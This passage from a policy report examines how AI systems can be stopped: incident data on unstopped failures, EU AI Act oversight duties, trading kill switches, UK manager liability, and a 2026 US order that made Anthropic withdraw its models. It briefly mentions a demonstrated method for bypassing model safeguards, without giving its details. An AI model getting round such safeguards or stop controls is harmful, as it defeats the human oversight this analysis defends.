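The 80% figure covers only reported AI failures, and people rarely report a failure that somebody caught in time. Suppose 1,000 systems malfunction, and staff stop 900 of them before anyone is hurt and don't report them. The other 100 reach the database, and somebody stops 20 of those. The database would show that 80% went unstopped, but the true figure would be 8%. This problem affects technical cutoffs most, since a cutoff that works well leaves little to report.

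Perez's definition of a stop is also debatable. He excludes withdrawals made after the harm is complete, so he records no stop for a Californian shopping mall that took its security robots out of service days after one hit a small child. But he counts Uber's suspension of testing after the death in Tempe, and he counts Robodebt as a court-ordered stop while noting that the government had already abandoned the method. Some of the 241 stops therefore did not help the people already harmed.

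In 80% of incidents, the two AI coders agreed on what stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop had been possible in only 60%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. These values are modest, although kappa tends to look low when most cases fall into one category. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the AI coders had agreed, and changed the coding of five.

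The finding that most systems went unstopped still holds. Of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically without relying on Perez's rules, 83% had no stop.

The distinction between incidents where someone had the power to stop the system but didn't use it and incidents where nobody had that power is less reliable. The coders disagreed about it in 273 of the 972 incidents, and Perez's main example shows why. American courts have used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Perez says nobody had the authority to withdraw it, but Wisconsin's Supreme Court heard a challenge to COMPAS and allowed its use with some cautions. The court seems to have had the power to stop the program and chosen not to.

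The least well-supported result is that authority is missing more often than technology. One of Perez's rules was to class deepfakes and similar AI-generated content on platforms as legal gaps, because he judged that a duty to remove them was missing. A critic could object that nobody can reliably screen out such content before it spreads, as Perez acknowledges in his coding instructions. To test the rule, he reclassified as technical gaps the 78 cases it had settled when the coders disagreed, which lowered the legal share from 80% to 68%.

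That test is too weak, because the coders also applied the rule while coding. Both cited it in 249 of the 506 cases. Leaving those cases out reduces the legal share to 67%, and counting them as technical reduces it to 41%, which overturns the result. So whether the main gap is legal or technical depends largely on how one classifies deepfakes.

### Stop buttons in the EU AI Act

Perez also surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something, and only three of those, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, cover a system while it is running. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not provide for halting a model that is already running.

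The EU's AI Act puts its main duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design the system so that an overseer can interrupt it and bring it to a safe state. Article 26 covers the deployer. Its text, as given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, requires deployers to:

- appoint overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support";
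- monitor the system according to the provider's instructions;
- suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk;
- keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

In a workplace, deployers must also tell the affected workers and their representatives, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*, an official summary.

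The Executable Company's checklist for reviewers resembles this list of what an overseer needs, but also includes time and evidence. The Act doesn't specify whether three minutes per claim counts as "necessary support", though a regulator might decide that it doesn't.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union amended the Act in 2026 to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private company could therefore install a system in November 2027 and avoid the duties as long as the design stays much the same.

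The delay arose because the Act relies on technical standards to spell out what compliance involves, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, lists only one published standard by October 2026, on quality management. So there has been no enforcement of Articles 14 and 26, and there can't be any for another year.

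The Act will also not cover many delegated functions. Its high-risk list includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance but not household claims, so the list probably does not include the insurer's agent. The Act excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it probably would not have covered Robodebt, Horizon or Knight Capital's trading program.

It is hard to work out how the duties apply to AI agents. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain that the Act does not use "agent" as a legal category, so an agent's treatment depends on what it does and whose rights it affects. They wrote in April that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. They concluded that a high-risk agent cannot currently comply if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. That is a strict reading, but it is hard to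 see how an overseer could judge a system if nobody had recorded how its behaviour changed.

Perez has three further criticisms of the Act. The deployer decides for itself whether it has seen a risk, using the provider's instructions. Nobody has to confirm that a suspended system has actually stopped, and no rule says who may restart it. Public authorities work slowly and can't press the stop button that Article 14 requires. They can order a dangerous system off the market, but the operator may have up to 15 working days to act.

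### Kill functions in automated trading

The law is much more specific about trading programs. An EU regulation in force since January 2018 requires firms that use them to have a "kill functionality", which can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders on every market they are connected to. Firms must monitor their trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. Their compliance staff must always be able to use the kill function or directly contact someone who can.

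The rule about compliance staff is particularly useful because it gives a say to people who don't earn their living from the trades. At the insurer, the complaints team could have that role.

The main American rule, issued by the SEC in 2010, instead requires brokers with direct access to a market to stop orders that exceed preset limits from reaching it. The broker must control those limits itself, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. The rule doesn't specifically require a kill switch. The US futures regulator proposed requiring one in 2015 but dropped the plan in 2020.

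Regulators have enforced these duties. The SEC's first case under its rule was against Knight Capital. In Britain, which kept similar rules after leaving the EU, regulators fined Citigroup's London trading firm £61.6 million in 2024. A trader had meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order worth $444 billion. The firm's controls blocked $255 billion of it and let the rest through to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that the trader could dismiss a pop-up warning without reading all the alerts in it, and that staff took too long to pass on alerts from the firm's monitoring.

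The Citigroup case supports having both automatic and human controls. The automatic limit instantly blocked more than half of the erroneous order, and a person stopped nearly all of the rest. However, the firm had a stop control, limits and alerts, and still let through an order thousands of times too large.

Trading is easier to regulate in this way than most work that AI agents do. One firm controls its own orders, it can cancel them in moments, and a mistaken stop usually loses it only some business. If the insurer stopped its system, it would have to decide what happens to 1,700 customers a day. But an organisation can still adopt the most basic part of the trading rules, which is a tested way to cancel everything that has not yet taken effect.

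### Senior managers and Singapore's framework

British financial law also makes individual managers answerable for failures. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and insurers since 2018, a firm must give regulators a written statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the manager in charge of that area, but only by proving that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. The regime applies whether people or software do the work, and it doesn't require any particular way to stop a system.

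The clearest technology case so far concerns TSB, a British bank that locked many customers out of their accounts when it moved them to a new computer system in 2018. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure that the bank properly checked whether its main supplier was ready. The same reasoning would apply to a manager who trusted an AI vendor's assurances without testing them.

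There is little evidence on whether the regime prevents failures. In a 2020 evaluation by the PRA, around 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individuals' behaviour, but the PRA regulates those firms, which may have influenced their answers. One fine of £81,620 is unlikely to deter many executives, although the risk of losing their reputation might.

Singapore has chosen guidance over law, and in January 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for AI agents. The framework recommends assessing risks before deployment, limiting what an agent can access, requiring human approval at important points such as irreversible actions, and checking that this approval still works in practice. Under the framework, organisations remain accountable for what their agents do and should divide responsibilities clearly among managers, technical teams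 and users.

| Rules | Who must be able to stop what | Force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers must be able to interrupt a high-risk AI system | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | The deployer must suspend its own use if it sees a risk | Binding from the same dates |
| EU trading rules | A trading firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once | Binding since 2018 |
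| US market access rule | A broker must block orders above its limits | Binding, with penalties since 2013 |
| UK Senior Managers Regime | No specific stop control; a named manager must take reasonable steps | Binding, with one prominent fine over technology |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Organisations should limit agents and set points for human approval | Voluntary |

Singapore's framework deals with agents' permissions and approvals more directly than the binding rules do, but a company under pressure to cut costs can ignore it without penalty. The trading rules carry penalties but have a narrow scope.

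### The US government's order to Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government stopped an AI product without using any law on AI. Anthropic had released two versions of its strongest model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards that passed questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and was for a small group of cybersecurity and infrastructure organisations.

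On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own employees, from both models. Axios reported that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

The government cited a demonstrated method for getting round the safeguards. If that method gave the public Mythos-level help with hacking, the government had a good reason to act before holding a public hearing, because a hearing could have prompted attackers to hurry. Officials may also have had intelligence they couldn't reveal. But the government has not published the order or its legal basis, or disclosed any specific finding about national security. Most of what outsiders know about the order comes from Anthropic.

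Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It then trained a classifier that blocked the method and restored access in stages until Fable 5 was available worldwide on 1 July.

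Anthropic's repair suggests that the weakness was worth fixing, which partly supports the government, but it doesn't show that withdrawing both models from everyone for up to 19 days was proportionate. The order was also badly matched to the danger, because nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a hacking tool, and the withdrawal took Mythos 5 away from the people defending against attacks.

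The order also shows that a deployer can lose its system without doing anything wrong. If the insurer's agent had relied on Fable 5 alone, 19 days without it would have left 32,300 claims unanswered. Few companies probably depended on a model that had been public for three days, but the same order against an older model would be far more disruptive. Perez proposes a legal duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a minimum service going when their AI stops. The insurer isn't on that list, but it could prepare by testing a second model or agreeing in advance which claims its ten remaining handlers would take first.

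### Bills that would create a power to stop

Congress has given no agency a general power to halt an AI system. A week before the directive, the president signed an executive order that set up voluntary government access to new models but expressly did not authorise compulsory approval.

The AI Kill Switch Act would go much further. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 with one Republican co-sponsor. Large developers would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off particular users and shut the system down. After a serious incident, as defined in the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so. The House sent the bill to a subcommittee, and it had not become law when Perez wrote in October. In December, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three other proposals in Congress that would let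 the government block dangerous models, and none of those was law either.

Under the Kill Switch Act, Anthropic would have had a quicker answer than it got in June. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, get a decision within five days and then go to court. The order would stay in force in the meantime, which would protect the public if the danger is real. On Perez's reading, though, the secretary could act only after an incident, so the act might not have allowed the June order, which was about a possible danger. Waiting for harm is a poor way to regulate hacking tools, but letting officials act on a mere possibility requires stronger safeguards against misuse. Perez suggests that emergency orders should include reasons and conditions for restarting, and should expire unless renewed.

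States have mostly required companies to report problems. California and New York passed laws that make developers of the most advanced models report serious safety incidents, within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Neither law gives anyone the power to stop a model. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it. Twelve states have laws on companion chatbots, and none requires the company to end a conversation with a user in crisis. A California bill would have required a pause in the conversation until a person had reviewed it, but the bill did not pass.

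Regulators have used existing consumer law to stop some harmful AI systems. The Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete face recognition models it had trained without proper consent. In 2024 a court order sought by the commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years and required it to delete the related models. Such orders can stop a harmful system permanently, but they come long after the harm begins. Outsiders also have difficulty checking that a company has deleted every copy of a model, and both orders relied on the company's own sworn statement.

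Some researchers propose building the power to stop AI systems into the processors that run them. A chip would need regular authorisation from its maker or a regulator, and would stop running without it. Like OpenAI's rule for unresolved alerts, this would make a pause the default. It would also give whoever issues the authorisation enormous power over every company that uses the chips, and a fault in the process could stop many harmless systems at once.

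### Liability for the person at the screen

The EU AI Act and the British regime both require an organisation to name people, but the AI Act's overseer may be a junior employee watching a screen, while the British senior manager sets the budget and can change how the work is done. Whether individuals should be liable for an AI system's mistakes depends a good deal on which of these roles they have.

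The escalator is a good argument for naming somebody responsible for stopping a system. Everyone in the station had the right to press the button, but it was an employee who finally did. If any of fifty handlers may pause the insurer's agent, each can assume that a colleague will do it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's flying experiment also suggests that personal responsibility makes people more careful.

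The Tempe case is the obvious argument on the other side, because the criminal penalty fell on the operator and not on Uber. The worry is that, even if she was at fault, an organisation with a named overseer has less reason to fix its own part of the problem. Green has the same worry about government agencies.

Defenders of individual liability can reply that holding a person responsible doesn't stop the law from holding the company responsible too. Regulators fined both TSB and Abarca, and the bank's fine was almost 600 times larger. The AI Act's fines also apply to companies, not to the overseers they appoint. This reply is good where the law works that way, but it fails where prosecutors find it easier to prove one person's lapse than a company's bad planning, as they apparently did in Arizona.

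British law sensibly limits a person's responsibility to the steps they could reasonably have taken. At the insurer, responsibility would usually fall on whoever set the target rather than on a handler with three minutes per claim. If the deputy manager sees a run of wrong refusals at night and has no login for the stop control, the claims manager would have to explain why they never arranged one.

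Senior managers who fear being held liable may collect documents that prove they took "reasonable steps", such as signed statements from overseers, instead of improving the system. Regulators can guard against this by asking for evidence that is hard to fake, such as the number of planted errors that overseers caught or the time a practice shutdown took.

The law also does more to punish failure to stop a harmful AI system than to protect someone who stops a system unnecessarily. California and Connecticut forbid the developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger, and the EU protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. These protections for reporting would not obviously help a deputy manager who halts the claims agent on a busy night and turns out to be wrong. The manager will also know, before halting it, that the backlog will be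 visible by morning and that any harm avoided may never be.
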